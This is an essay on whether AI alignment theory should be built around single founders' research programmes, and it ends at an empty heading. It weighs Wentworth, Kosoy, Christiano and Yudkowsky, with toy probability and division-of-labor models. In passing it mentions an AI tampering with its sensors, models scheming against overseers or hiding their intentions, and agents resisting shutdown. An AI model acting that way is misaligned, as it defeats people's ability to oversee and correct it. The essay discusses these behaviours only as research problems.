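# Should AI alignment theory be organized around single founders' visions?

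## What it means to build alignment theory around one founder

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. It is only one part of AI safety, since a system that reliably does what its user wants can still serve a bad user. Most alignment researchers experiment on existing models by adjusting the training, looking at the behaviour and adjusting again. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, roughly estimates that more than 500 full-time staff do that kind of work.

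Alignment theory is the much smaller, conceptual and mathematical branch of alignment research. Theorists define concepts, such as what an agent is or what it means for one agent to try to help another, and prove theorems about them. They also look for arguments that a training method would produce a safe system. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, for example, wants proofs that a safety procedure would guarantee some stated property in the limit, given enough good human data, training time and network capacity.

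A worked case makes this less abstract. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, wants to know why very different minds might arrive at the same concepts. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, starts from a box of gas. Collisions between the molecules amplify any uncertainty about their velocities, until an observer can predict nothing beyond what follows from the total energy, the number of particles and the volume. A human and a superintelligence would end up with the same short summary. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell built a definition on this idea. A "natural latent" is a variable Λ that summarizes two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, under two conditions: an observer can recover Λ from either part alone, and once the observer knows Λ, neither part carries further information about the other, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). (In practice both conditions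 hold only approximately.)

A mathematician can check theorems about natural latents without caring about AI. But whether the theorems help align an AI depends on the rest of Wentworth's plan, in which researchers learn to read an AI's internal concepts, find one that would make a good goal, and direct the AI's planning toward it.

Researchers often call alignment preparadigmatic, a word they take from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explainer from a group that works on the mathematics of agents, defines it as the lack of any generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, but adds that researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems that need them. Wentworth gave a fuller account in his founding essay of 2021, *The Plan*. He wrote that nobody yet knows which questions about agency and alignment matter most, which approximations work,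 what researchers can safely ignore, or how to divide the problem into parts, whereas engineers know all of this about putting satellites into orbit.

His example of the trouble is the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns agents that make copies or successors of themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organization in the field, formulated it as one proof system proving things about the next. Wentworth saw it as a baseline model of evolution that could be compared with real biology. The field has no accepted method for choosing between the two formulations. Its research also has little continuity. Gavin Leech, who compiled an index of active agendas in 2023, found that they had changed completely in the five years since he joined the field.

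Alex Altair, who runs Dovetail, pointed out in a dialogue with Elizabeth Van Nostrand that agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, is more like mathematics than science, so it is unclear what having a paradigm would mean there. Whether or not the term applies, a field without agreed concepts has no ready-made problems to give newcomers. Somebody has to supply the concepts first, and in alignment theory that has often been one person.

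### Three tests for a single-architect programme

A research agenda is a stated set of problems, with an argument for why solving them would help, and it does not need a founder. In the *Methodology* notes to their survey, Arb Research's team counted as an agenda any body of work with similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and they described the largest agenda on their list, the routine adjustment of models at AI companies, as leaderless.

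A single-architect programme is a narrower thing. One person sets its core concepts, the same person chooses the problems and their order, and that person decides what counts as success. The usual examples are these:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, where his ideas set the direction of the early work on agent foundations.
- Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose theorists look for formal ways to explain what a neural network is doing and to get at what it knows.
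- Vanessa Kosoy is building a mathematical theory of agents, and of what it means for two agents to be aligned, out of computational learning theory; she calls it the learning-theoretic agenda.
- John Wentworth studies natural abstractions, on the hypothesis that many kinds of mind learn similar concepts because the world itself favours them.
- David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed an architecture in which AI builds a model of the world that people can understand, and formal verification then checks the AI's plans against it.

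Wentworth's programme is a good one to try the tests on because he has published his reasoning. The central concepts and the order of work are his. In *The Plan* he put abstraction first, followed by "selection theorems", results about the kinds of system that search processes such as evolution or gradient descent tend to find. Abstraction was still the main subject four years later. He gave the plan better than even odds of working in time and expected the field to reach a paradigm within about five years. He wrote that he would at least have a workable one himself, but he was less sure whether others would adopt it.

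In the 2025 update, Wentworth called natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and described the search for the next one as wide open. A commenter who admitted to not having followed the work in detail since mid-2024 replied that natural latents did not look like much progress, because Wentworth had gone straight from a few examples to a general theory. Outsiders can check the proofs, but there is no agreed standard for settling this disagreement. It depends on what the core problem is, and Wentworth's answer to that is part of his framework.

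The tests are matters of degree, and a single architect need not work alone. Arb Research estimated that three full-time people worked on the learning-theoretic agenda in 2025, and named two besides Kosoy. Her colleagues can prove important theorems, and the programme still has one architect as long as she supplies the core definitions and chooses the problems. The UK institute's team fits the description much less well, because several people wrote its agenda and they draw on complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, where plenty of outside specialists can judge a proof. People outside a programme can also develop the topic it made prominent. The survey includes Sam Eisenstat's "condensation", another theory of concepts, under natural abstractions, so that topic now has at least two architects, even if Wentworth's own programme has one.

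### Organization inside a programme, spread across a field

Who designs a programme is one choice. How a field distributes its money and people is another, and the debate about founders often runs the two together. Crossing them gives four cases:

| | Most money and people in one programme | Money and people across many programmes |
|---|---|---|
| **One architect in each programme** | One founder's framework dominates the field | Ten founders pursue ten frameworks side by side |
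| **Several architects in each programme** | A group jointly designs one large programme | Many groups each design their own programme |

A field can have ten programmes, each built around a different founder's framework. Objecting to betting everything on one thinker is therefore a reason to want several programmes, but not yet a reason to prefer groups to founders. Similarly, a claim about how researchers work together may not settle how many programmes to fund. Nate Soares of MIRI has claimed that researchers with a vision of their own do not "stack", meaning that two of them on one programme do not get twice as far. If he is right, that matters for how to staff a programme, but leaves open how many to fund.

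Researchers can also spread effort without multiplying frameworks by working on modular problems, which outsiders can work on and others can judge without accepting the framework they came from. Eric Neyman at ARC published such a problem, a conjecture called the computational no-coincidence principle. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, then wrote a paper that bears on the conjecture for wide neural networks. A single-architect programme can therefore produce modular problems, so a funder who likes them can still back founders.

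Counting programmes can overstate the variety in a field. Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a companion page to the Arb survey, sorts agendas by the core problems they might solve, using a list from a 2023 post by Dalrymple. Twenty-four agendas fall under the difficulty of specifying human values, and six under the tendency of a goal-directed agent to resist shutdown or modification. Anyone who uses the survey to compare dozens of programmes is therefore comparing them partly by one person's idea of what the problems are. The sorting doesn't show that the researchers themselves think in Dalrymple's terms, because the reviewers did it, and they label the list as one particular view of the field.

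### Where the evidence bears

The main appeal of a single founder is conceptual coherence, since the parts of the theory share definitions and serve one plan. Wentworth chose abstraction because he thought progress on several questions depended on it: how to pick out an agent inside a larger system, how to translate an AI's concepts into human ones, and how to formalize the fact that people care about trees and cars rather than quantum fields. One account of abstraction has to serve all of these, which makes the theory coherent but not necessarily correct. Separate teams using different definitions might each succeed and still find that their results do not fit together.

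A programme is legible to the extent that outsiders can tell whether it is making progress. Wentworth conceded in *The Plan* that he did not expect the approaches he was most hopeful about to look plausible to other people yet. That may be an honest description of early work, but a researcher at a dead end would write the same thing. Surveys are of limited help because they lean towards work that is already legible. *Methodology* admits that the reviewers tried to include early and obscure work and mostly failed.

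Evaluating a programme can be hard even for someone who understands it perfectly. Scientists with rival theories can often run an experiment for which the theories predict different results. The essay *Disagreements about Alignment* explains why this may not work for alignment strategies, because they concern systems more capable than those available for testing, and the first attempt on such a system might have to succeed. Researchers disagree about how much can be learned from weaker systems. At one extreme, aligning a weaker system shows how to align a stronger one, and alignment is an ordinary science. At the other, success on the weaker system is no evidence about the stronger one.

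Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) is an unusually frank statement of a position near the second extreme. He finds it hard to think of any experiment that would be relevant to his work, which he compares to the theory of computation Turing developed before modern computers existed. A reply to the essay objects that a theory of agents should help explain humans and current AI models, both of which can be studied now. The same critic suspects a selection effect, in which people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Another commenter responded with a list that included relativity, information theory and Turing machines, and noted that most experiments also produce nothing useful. Neither side counted cases, so the exchange doesn't show how often theory developed without experiments succeeds.

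Another risk is a framework that outsiders cannot check, because work inside a framework does little to test its foundations. *Disagreements about Alignment* compares working inside a framework to rowing and testing its foundations to steering, and raises the question of how many people fully understand Christiano's agenda. Arb Research's survey offers some evidence on this for a few programmes. It lists four critiques of natural abstractions but only one of the learning-theoretic agenda, by David Matolcsi, who also wrote the only critique listed under ARC's line of work. The reviewers warn that their coverage of critiques is probably poor, and a short list could also mean that critics found little to attack. But if the true number for each of these two highly mathematical programmes is close to one, a single reader has done much of the outside checking of both.

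These issues affect funders, senior researchers and new recruits differently. A funder chooses among the programmes in the table, usually without the months needed to learn each framework, and may rely on other funders' judgement. The survey lists four funders for the learning-theoretic agenda, which has three people. A senior researcher with an idea must choose whether to found a programme, join someone else's, or separate out a part of the idea that strangers could solve. A mathematician deciding whom to join takes a more personal risk. She may spend a year or more learning one founder's definitions before she can judge whether they were worth learning, and if the founder drops them, the theorems that use them may no longer be useful to anyone, even though they are still true.

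## Arguments from the nature of the problem: one coherent framework or separable problems

Nate Soares's February 2023 essay "AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack" appeared on LessWrong, the forum where much alignment theory is first published. He had noticed that whenever skilled people with their own ideas entered the field, they pursued a new direction and did little to advance the work of those already there. If he is right, Christiano's work does not bring Yudkowsky's programme closer to completion, and Wentworth's work speeds up neither. Recruiting more founders would then add programmes without making any of them faster, so a solution might come no sooner.

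One explanation came up in the discussion of the essay. The space of possible approaches is enormous, and most people cannot make progress without an intuition to guide them through it, which very few have. Two people who have one will probably choose very different approaches. If so, better management would not make founders' efforts add up.

### A thirty-year toy case

Soares illustrated the point with a model that he admitted was crude, in which every founder's vision would succeed, but only after 30 years of study along that founder's own path. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky counted twenty-one years since he had taken up the problem, so he started in 2001 and would finish in 2031. Wentworth published his plan in 2021 and would finish in 2051. Ten new founders who start in 2026 would all finish in 2056, so neither they nor Wentworth would make the first solution arrive any sooner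 than 2031.

This result comes from giving every path the same length. Suppose instead that a path is equally likely to take any time between 10 and 50 years, so that the average is still 30. If n founders start together, the expected wait for the first of them to finish is 10 + 40/(n + 1) years. That is 30 years for one founder and about 13.6 for ten. With ten founders, the field gets its answer in less than half the time, even if they don't help each other, because it only has to wait for the quickest path.

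The toy case also assumes that every vision works. One commenter on the essay thought that most research directions probably produce almost nothing, and that nobody knows which ones until someone checks. If each of ten visions independently has a 10% chance of working, the probability that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the probability that at least one works is about 65%.

The 65% figure depends heavily on the visions succeeding or failing independently. Founders who read the same early essays may all have picked up the same mistake, such as a wrong picture of what advanced AI will look like. Let q be the probability that all ten visions share a mistake that makes them fail. To keep each vision's overall chance of success at 10%, its chance without such a mistake must be 0.1/(1 − q). The probability that at least one succeeds is then (1 − q) × [1 − (1 − 0.1/(1 − q))^10].

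| Probability of a fatal shared mistake (q) | Each vision's chance if there is none | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% |

In the bottom row, ten founders are worth no more than one. Nobody has measured q for alignment theory, but there is some reason to doubt that it is small. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, drawing on about a decade of his own attempts at these problems, warns in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* that people often go years without questioning assumptions that greatly affect what they work on, and by then they are stuck in a research life that depends on those assumptions.

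Spreading effort can also lower the chance of success. If ten programmes each get a tenth of the budget and each has a 1% chance, the probability of at least one success is 9.6%, slightly worse than the 10% from one programme with all the money. (The philosopher Philip Kitcher built a formal model of this kind of trade-off.) But this assumes that a programme's chance of success is proportional to its funding, and Soares's premise counts against that. If additional founders barely speed up an existing programme, moving them out barely slows it down, and they would do more good starting something else. His essay therefore gives reason to expect a long wait, but little reason to fund fewer founders.

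### How permanent is the failure to stack?

Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher who has since worked at ARC, replied to Soares that the situation was less bleak and partly due to how the field happens to behave. He said people do work in parallel on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, and on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Several groups worked on each, and both areas had grown substantially. But Hilton acknowledged that he and Soares disagreed about the value of these areas. Soares's claim is about people with promising directions, so work that Soares considers irrelevant cannot refute it.

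A better counterexample would be a founder's result that was useful to another founder, and Christiano's observation about the universal prior may be one. The universal prior is an ideal of prediction that weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Christiano observed that it is "malign", because some of the simple hypotheses contain agents that could shape the predictions to suit themselves. In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Kosoy traces the fault to priors that privilege the reasoner's own point of view, and claims that the agents in her theory arguably avoid it. Christiano's observation gave Kosoy a test she could apply to her own definitions, which is some help, though far less than halving the time to a solution.

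Hilton was harsher about founders who work alone. He thought that when someone has pursued a direction for many years and failed to get anyone else on board, part of the explanation may be that the direction isn't very productive. He did not name any agenda. The strength of this evidence depends on how often good directions attract collaborators. Suppose that half of all directions are good, and that a good one finds collaborators within a decade 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. A direction that has found none after a decade then has a 25% chance of being good. If good directions find collaborators only 50% of the time, because they are hard to understand or hard to fund, the chance is about 45%, close to the initial 50%.

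The second case may be closer to the truth for mathematical work. Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, asked for money to hire a third researcher and raised nothing. Another commenter on Soares's essay reported that most people they talked to thought they had to fit somebody else's idea of alignment research to get paid. Funders may have refused because they judged the work unpromising. A lack of collaborators counts more against a founder who had money and qualified applicants but still could not keep anybody.

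Hilton also suspected a fixable coordination failure, since too many people may be trying to build a strategy from scratch. His own method was to form a view of the problem, use it to narrow the options to agendas he found plausible, and then rely much more on other people's judgement to choose among them. People who choose this way can find work on an existing agenda. Kosoy, for example, wrote in February 2025 that hers had many directions that researchers could pursue in parallel. But everyone who adopts a founder's judgement about what matters also adopts the founder's mistakes, which moves the field toward the lower rows of the table above. Benson-Tilsen gives nearly the opposite advice, to study what others have learned and defer as little as possible.

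Finally, Hilton expected AI progress to help by making it clearer which directions are worth pursuing and by turning theories into methods that people can test and revise. Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), is also hopeful about experiments, but expects that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. A product that sells well doesn't force anyone to rethink, as a collapsed bridge does, so researchers will have to look for the clarity Hilton expects. Theories that nobody can connect to existing systems may not benefit at all.

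### The case for a coherent framework

Theorems can be combined only if their definitions match. Suppose one team proves that any agent meeting definition A will accept correction, and another proves that a certain training method produces agents meeting definition B. These results don't show that the trained system will accept correction until somebody proves that B implies A, which may be harder than proving either theorem. A single architect can avoid this problem by choosing compatible definitions from the start.

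Kosoy's view of other people's work follows from this. In her 2025 call for students, she wrote that she considered some other agendas useful, but "mostly inasmuch as they can be combined with" her own. If partial results only count as parts of a complete plan, she is right to value other agendas this way, though a founder's confidence in her own programme is poor evidence for it. In her review of Christiano, she similarly argues that experiments are especially valuable when a solid theory exists to interpret and extrapolate their results, and she thinks that theory is sorely missing.

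She also doubts that people can always divide reasoning into pieces and check each piece separately. She is criticizing "factored cognition", a family of proposals in which human overseers each validate one small step of an AI's work. The proposals are modeled on formal proof, where checking every line is enough to check the whole. Kosoy objects that reasoning in general doesn't work this way, because a complicated informal argument may have its own half-formal language, which a reader who sees only a fragment cannot learn. She is discussing the oversight of AI, but if she is right, the same difficulty affects research, and an able stranger who receives one piece of a founder's theory may be unable to judge it.

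Working on components separately may also leave the hard part of the problem unaddressed. Benson-Tilsen advises beginners to practise inventing and breaking complete proposals for a safe AI, because otherwise they will not learn about "shell games", in which the hard part is always assumed to be handled elsewhere in the proposal. For example, the designers of a planner might rely on a checker to catch dangerous plans, while the checker's designers assume that the planner never tries to fool it. Both teams could then meet their specifications without either working on the hard part.

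This makes a coherent plan fragile. If a plan needs five results, and each has an independent 80% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%. On average, four of the five results succeed, but if they are useless outside the plan, the successful ones are wasted about two times in three.

### Does the work need a particular kind of person?

Yudkowsky bases his argument on researchers' abilities rather than on definitions. In the MIRI essay, a list of more than forty reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that reading the list cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher, and that a peer of his could have written it from scratch, unprompted. He reasoned that the list certainly contains mistakes, and that finding and fixing them takes the same ability as writing the list. He added that the field cannot recognize real progress, and that funders cannot tell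 good work from bad unless he supervises them, which he lacks the stamina to do.

Yudkowsky meant this as something close to an argument against organizing the field around him. He had tried to replace himself and failed, and he took the world's reliance on "one tired guy with health problems" as a sign that it would not survive. He thought that in a world that does survive, the key people look for flaws in their own plans.

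Christiano rejected the test. He thought the list was mostly rhetoric or teaching, and that its selection of important ideas reflected Yudkowsky's own focus, so other people had no particular reason to write it. His counterexample was ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even where people cannot check. By his count, the report described at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. One is that an AI whose goal refers to sensor readings can achieve it by tampering with the sensors. About half of the ten overlapped with Yudkowsky's, as one would expect if both lists partly reflect their writers' interests, although Christiano was hardly a neutral judge of his own organization's report.

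A commenter on Christiano's reply could think of no other field with such a rule, since nobody expects a researcher to have discovered climate change independently before helping to mitigate it. Also, once Yudkowsky had published the list, no later recruit could show that they would have written it unprompted. These objections still leave room for a more modest demand, that a theorist should be able to find the flaws in a plan without having them pointed out. Christiano would probably accept that, since he agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties and that researchers gravitate to whatever is most tractable.

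The two disagree more sharply about plans. Yudkowsky complained that nobody has one. Christiano doubts that worlds where humanity survives have a plan in that sense, and argues that several approaches to alignment could work and only one has to. He also thinks Yudkowsky is too quick to dismiss a whole approach because of a fault in one version of it, when future researchers can choose the details that make it work. If Christiano is right, a partial result can be useful without a master plan.

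### The case for separable problems

People can contribute to a modular problem without first learning a founder's whole framework. For example, UK AISI's Alignment Project asks outsiders which large-scale variables describe how a network changes during training, and a physicist can work on that without taking a position on natural latents. More people can also check the answer, so errors are likely to be found sooner than in a theory that few people read.

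Results can also remain useful after the plan that produced them is abandoned. Even if ARC abandons the rest of its programme, anyone who proposes a training method can check whether it handles the sensor-tampering problem. Christiano gives another reason to value partial results. His own research deals with cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he thinks that much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier worlds, where a method that handles only part of the problem might be enough. In the five-part plan above, the four results that succeed on average would then be worth having even when the fifth fails.

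The main difficulty is that nobody can divide up a problem without a view of what the problem is. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, distinguish three things that researchers mean by alignment:

- Task reliability: the system does what its developers want it to do.
- Social judiciousness: the system, in the setting where people actually use it, does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
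- Takeover avoidance: an advanced system does not pursue goals of its own that would end human control.

They argue that the same work can serve one of these and damage another. For example, getting a language model to make up fewer false statements looks like a neutral, well-defined problem, and it helps against misinformation. But somebody worried about takeover may object that a more competent model that better understands its own situation could also be better at scheming against its overseers. Similarly, training a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable may please users while teaching the model to hide its intentions.

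Jha and colleagues' argument is conceptual. They leave it to future experiments to measure how often reducing false statements increases the abilities relevant to scheming. They also accept that some work, such as filtering training data, may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness while reducing task reliability only slightly. They make a good case that such conflicts can occur, but not that they affect most modular problems.

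The same difficulty arises within takeover avoidance, which is what alignment theorists mostly work on. The MIRI essay separates two designs for a safe AI. The first wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so people would not need to be able to stop it. The second is "corrigible", meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down even though its goals are not quite right. Yudkowsky considers both unworkable at present, the second somewhat less so, while Kosoy thinks having an AI learn human values is more promising than corrigibility. Proving that an agent will accept shutdown is a clean mathematical problem, but it is central to the second design and nearly irrelevant to the first, so anyone who puts it on a list of modular problems has partly taken a side. A funder could reduce the risk of taking sides by asking the founders of rival programmes which results they would all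 want.

### Frameworks that grow without correction

A founder who defines the terms, sets the problems and judges the answers can be wrong about the foundations and still produce valid theorems for years. Outsiders may not notice, because checking takes so much work. Adam Shimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021) is a long guide to infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel about how an agent can learn when the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers. Shimi thought Kosoy and Appel were very good at giving intuitions for their ideas, and he attributed the difficulty of understanding the theory mainly to its complexity. A reader who has spent months learning such a theory is no longer an entirely neutral judge of it.

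One critic, who had studied French philosophy before turning to agent foundations, was reminded of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Lacan added diagrams and algebra-like notation to Freud's ideas while other researchers were starting to build modern cognitive science. The comparison is unfair to the theorems about agents, because mathematicians can check their proofs but nobody can check Lacan's equations. It better fits the step from the definitions to real AI systems, which no proof covers.

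Defenders can reply that early theories always look idiosyncratic. Benson-Tilsen holds that the most important problems tend to be illegible, and that people who only discuss nice mathematical or empirical things are choosing problems because they are easy to study. He compares alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, most agent foundations work is mathematicians "screwing around", which takes a very long time but eventually leads to calculus, which is indispensable. Telling those mathematicians to stop because they had not built a rocket would have been a mistake. But most other Greek pursuits would not have helped build one, so the reply answers one objection to a framework without giving a reason to believe in it.

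Other evidence could help distinguish good theories from bad ones. Christiano argues that if Yudkowsky's intuitions rest on twenty years of evidence, Yudkowsky should make better predictions than people who do not share them. Failing that, Christiano wants explicit arguments that others can examine. A speaker who surveyed agent foundations for a university audience in Tokyo suggested asking, for example, whether any of today's models is an infra-Bayesian reasoner or has natural abstractions in its weights. Founders who claim that their theory covers every agent should at least say which answers would count against it.

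Rival founders can also correct each other. Kosoy thinks Christiano repeats a mistake that "plagues much of MIRI's research", which is to take formal proof as a good model of reasoning in general. She is free to say so because her own programme does not depend on Christiano's or MIRI's. A field with ten private frameworks therefore has a source of criticism that a field with one lacks, as long as the founders read each other. The founders are less likely to catch a mistake they all share.

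### How many years are left

Two forecasts from 2026 differ by decades, though they are about different events. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026), Jack Clark put the chance that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when forecasters expect artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gives 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The institute uses a demanding definition, under which the AI must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

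Suppose ten founders start in 2026, each with a 10% chance of having a vision that works, and the paths again take anywhere from 10 to 50 years. By 2050 they will have had 24 years, which is long enough for 35% of the paths. Each founder then has a 3.5% chance of a working theory by 2050, and the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is about 30%, compared with 65% if there were no deadline. By the end of 2028 the chance is zero for any number of founders, because even the shortest path takes 10 years.

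If AGI is coming soon, a new founder-led theory matters only if someone delays AGI or finds a way to develop the theory faster. In a comment on Kosoy's review, Yudkowsky said that he did not expect a solution on paper, and that humanity should back off and augment its own intelligence before going further. Benson-Tilsen also thinks stopping the development of more capable AI is more important than technical alignment work. Kosoy expects longer timelines than either Yudkowsky or Christiano because she thinks current AI lacks several key algorithmic properties that humans have. In her call for students, she argued that successful regulation would only provide more time, and that her agenda was the way to use it. Her method and her timelines support each other, so a funder who expects AGI in 2028 has reason to discount both.

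Using AI to speed up alignment research might favour modular problems. Christiano expects AI systems to accelerate this research before they become catastrophically dangerous, and thinks that checking a solution is usually much easier than producing one. Problems with precise statements and checkable answers are the easiest to hand to AI. Kosoy is less sure, because formal objectives may be much easier to specify for AI research than for alignment research. In that case, AI would speed up AI research first. Writing those specifications for alignment is conceptual work, and founders may be best placed to do it. A founder with three years left cannot finish a theory that takes 30 years, but might state some of its problems precisely enough for others to solve.

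## Models of how a research community should divide its effort

In the 1920s and 1930s, only a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces needed to move a continent were impossibly large. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that geology was better off with a stubborn minority working on the theory, even if the evidence gave each geologist good reason to drop it. By the same reasoning, a funder who thinks a programme is probably wrong may still have a reason to pay for it.

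Kitcher turned this into a small model. Each method has a "return function", the probability that it delivers the answer when n people work on it. The community wants to divide its people among the methods to maximize the total probability of an answer. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that two rival methods cannot both succeed, so their probabilities can be added. He also assumed that everybody can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

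### Ten chemists and two methods

In Kitcher's story, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Suppose there are ten chemists. With a people, crystallography succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−0.3a)), and with b people, model building succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−0.3b)). With unlimited staff, the probabilities would approach 0.6 and 0.3. Each additional person adds about 26% less to a method's chance of success than the one before.

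If all ten choose crystallography, the chance of an answer is about 0.57. If four of them build models instead, it is 0.50 + 0.21, or about 0.71. The tenth crystallographer adds only one percentage point, while the first model builder adds almost eight. For curves of this form, Kitcher derived the best number of people for the more promising method:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

N is the number of researchers, k measures how quickly the methods respond to extra staff, and p₁ and p₂ are the ceilings. Here n is about 6.2, so six chemists should do crystallography. A very small community should not split. With these curves, three chemists do slightly better if they all work on crystallography.

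The ten chemists may never reach the 6/4 split if each chooses independently. Someone working alone has a 16% chance of success with crystallography and an 8% chance with models, so if the chemists just want to use the method most likely to work, all ten pick crystallography. Kitcher then supposed that the chemists want a prize, and that everyone in the successful group is equally likely to win it. Each of ten crystallographers has a 5.7% chance of the prize, but a lone model builder would have 7.8%, so someone switches. The switching stops at eight crystallographers and two model builders. The community then has a 68% chance of an answer, and has made most of the improvement that the 6/4 split would bring.

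All this depends on the shape of the curves. Suppose instead that a method produces nothing with fewer than eight people, and reaches its ceiling with eight or more:

| Crystallographers / model builders | Chance of an answer, diminishing returns | Chance of an answer, threshold of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 57% | 60% |
| 8 / 2 | 68% | 60% |
| 6 / 4 | 71% | 0% |
| 5 / 5 | 70% | 0% |
| 2 / 8 | 54% | 30% |
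| 0 / 10 | 29% | 30% |

With the threshold, no split beats putting everyone on crystallography, and the 6/4 split that was best before is now worthless. So the case for spreading effort depends on whether returns diminish from the start or only come once a method has a critical mass of workers. Kitcher's own critical-mass curve is smoother, with returns that grow slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but the result is similar. The community should divide if less than half of the workforce is enough to bring either method to its ceiling. If a method can absorb the whole workforce, everyone should join the more promising one.

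A larger community has enough people for both methods but may get stuck on one. With twenty chemists and the same threshold, any split that leaves at least eight on each method has a 90% chance of an answer. But if all twenty start in crystallography, nobody gains by switching alone, because one model builder achieves nothing. A laboratory head who brings seven others, enough to reach the threshold, raises each one's chance of the prize from 3% to 3.75%. Kitcher concluded that a certain amount of local autocracy can make a community more flexible. This is a point in favour of founders who can bring a group with them, but it doesn't show whether they should also decide what counts as success.

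Nobody has measured which curve fits alignment theory. If Soares is right that several founders working together achieve little more than one, returns diminish sharply, and the field should have many small programmes. But a plan that is useless without all five of its results seems to fit the critical-mass curve better. One programme could also follow both curves, if one person can find the definitions but proving what follows from them takes a team.

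### Explorers, followers and a programming error

The chemists in Kitcher's model know how promising each method is. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) drops this assumption. It represents a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is an approach, which combines questions, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. The square's height is the importance of what a scientist would learn by using that approach. The grid is flat except for two hills. Simulated scientists start on the flat part and learn a square's height only after they or others have visited it.

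The simulation had three types of scientist. "Controls" ignore everyone else and climb when they notice a slope. "Followers" prefer higher neighbouring squares that somebody has already visited. "Mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that mavericks did far better than the others. After 200 rounds, 400 mavericks had explored 90% of the two hills, whereas 400 followers had covered only 17% after 1,000 rounds. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised that figure to 28%, an increase that seemed too large for the mavericks to have produced alone. Weisberg and Muldoon inferred that mavericks also help followers who are stuck.

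They recommended a few mavericks among many followers, but in their simulations a population of only mavericks did best. Their recommendation relies on a plausible assumption from outside the model, that mavericks cost more because they cannot borrow other people's techniques and equipment.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, then inspected the code. On flat ground, controls stood still 98% of the time, which the published rule did not call for. The followers' program had "greater than or equal to" where it should have had "greater than", so a lone follower on flat ground stepped back onto its own trail and moved between two squares forever. The corrected results for groups of ten look very different:

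| Ten scientists of one type | Runs that found both peaks, 2009 | Average rounds needed, 2009 | Runs that found both peaks, 2015 | Average rounds needed, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

Alexander and colleagues also recorded separately what each type discovered in a mixed group. A hundred followers explored 23% of the hills on their own and 21% when fifty mavericks joined them. The mavericks added their own discoveries but did not help the followers.

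This removes the evidence for the most quotable finding of 2009, but does not refute the idea behind it. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed the result that everybody should explore to implausible modelling choices. In her own landscape model, a community benefits from having some scientists who try novel approaches and others who follow them, but only under certain conditions. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduces the original results in a different programming language, but also gives evidence that small changes in the rules for individual scientists can make a large difference. A funder should therefore not take a ratio of explorers to followers from any of these simulations.

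Another experiment by Alexander and colleagues bears more directly on the argument about coherent frameworks. In it, a scientist accepts or rejects each of N propositions, and the value of each choice depends on K of the other choices. When these values were random, scientists who copied every change that had worked for a colleague did no better than scientists who worked alone. A belief that improves one person's theory may not fit the rest of another person's. When the values followed a regular pattern, copying saved a lot of time. With 96 propositions, each depending on four others, scientists who copied needed about 278 steps on average, compared with about 998 for those who worked alone.

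If alignment frameworks are like the random case, ten founders gain little from reading each other's results, even when the results are good. Alexander and colleagues suspect that learning from others helps when a problem breaks up into subproblems, which is what supporters of modular problems hope for. They add that researchers cannot know the shape of their landscape in advance.

### When less communication helps

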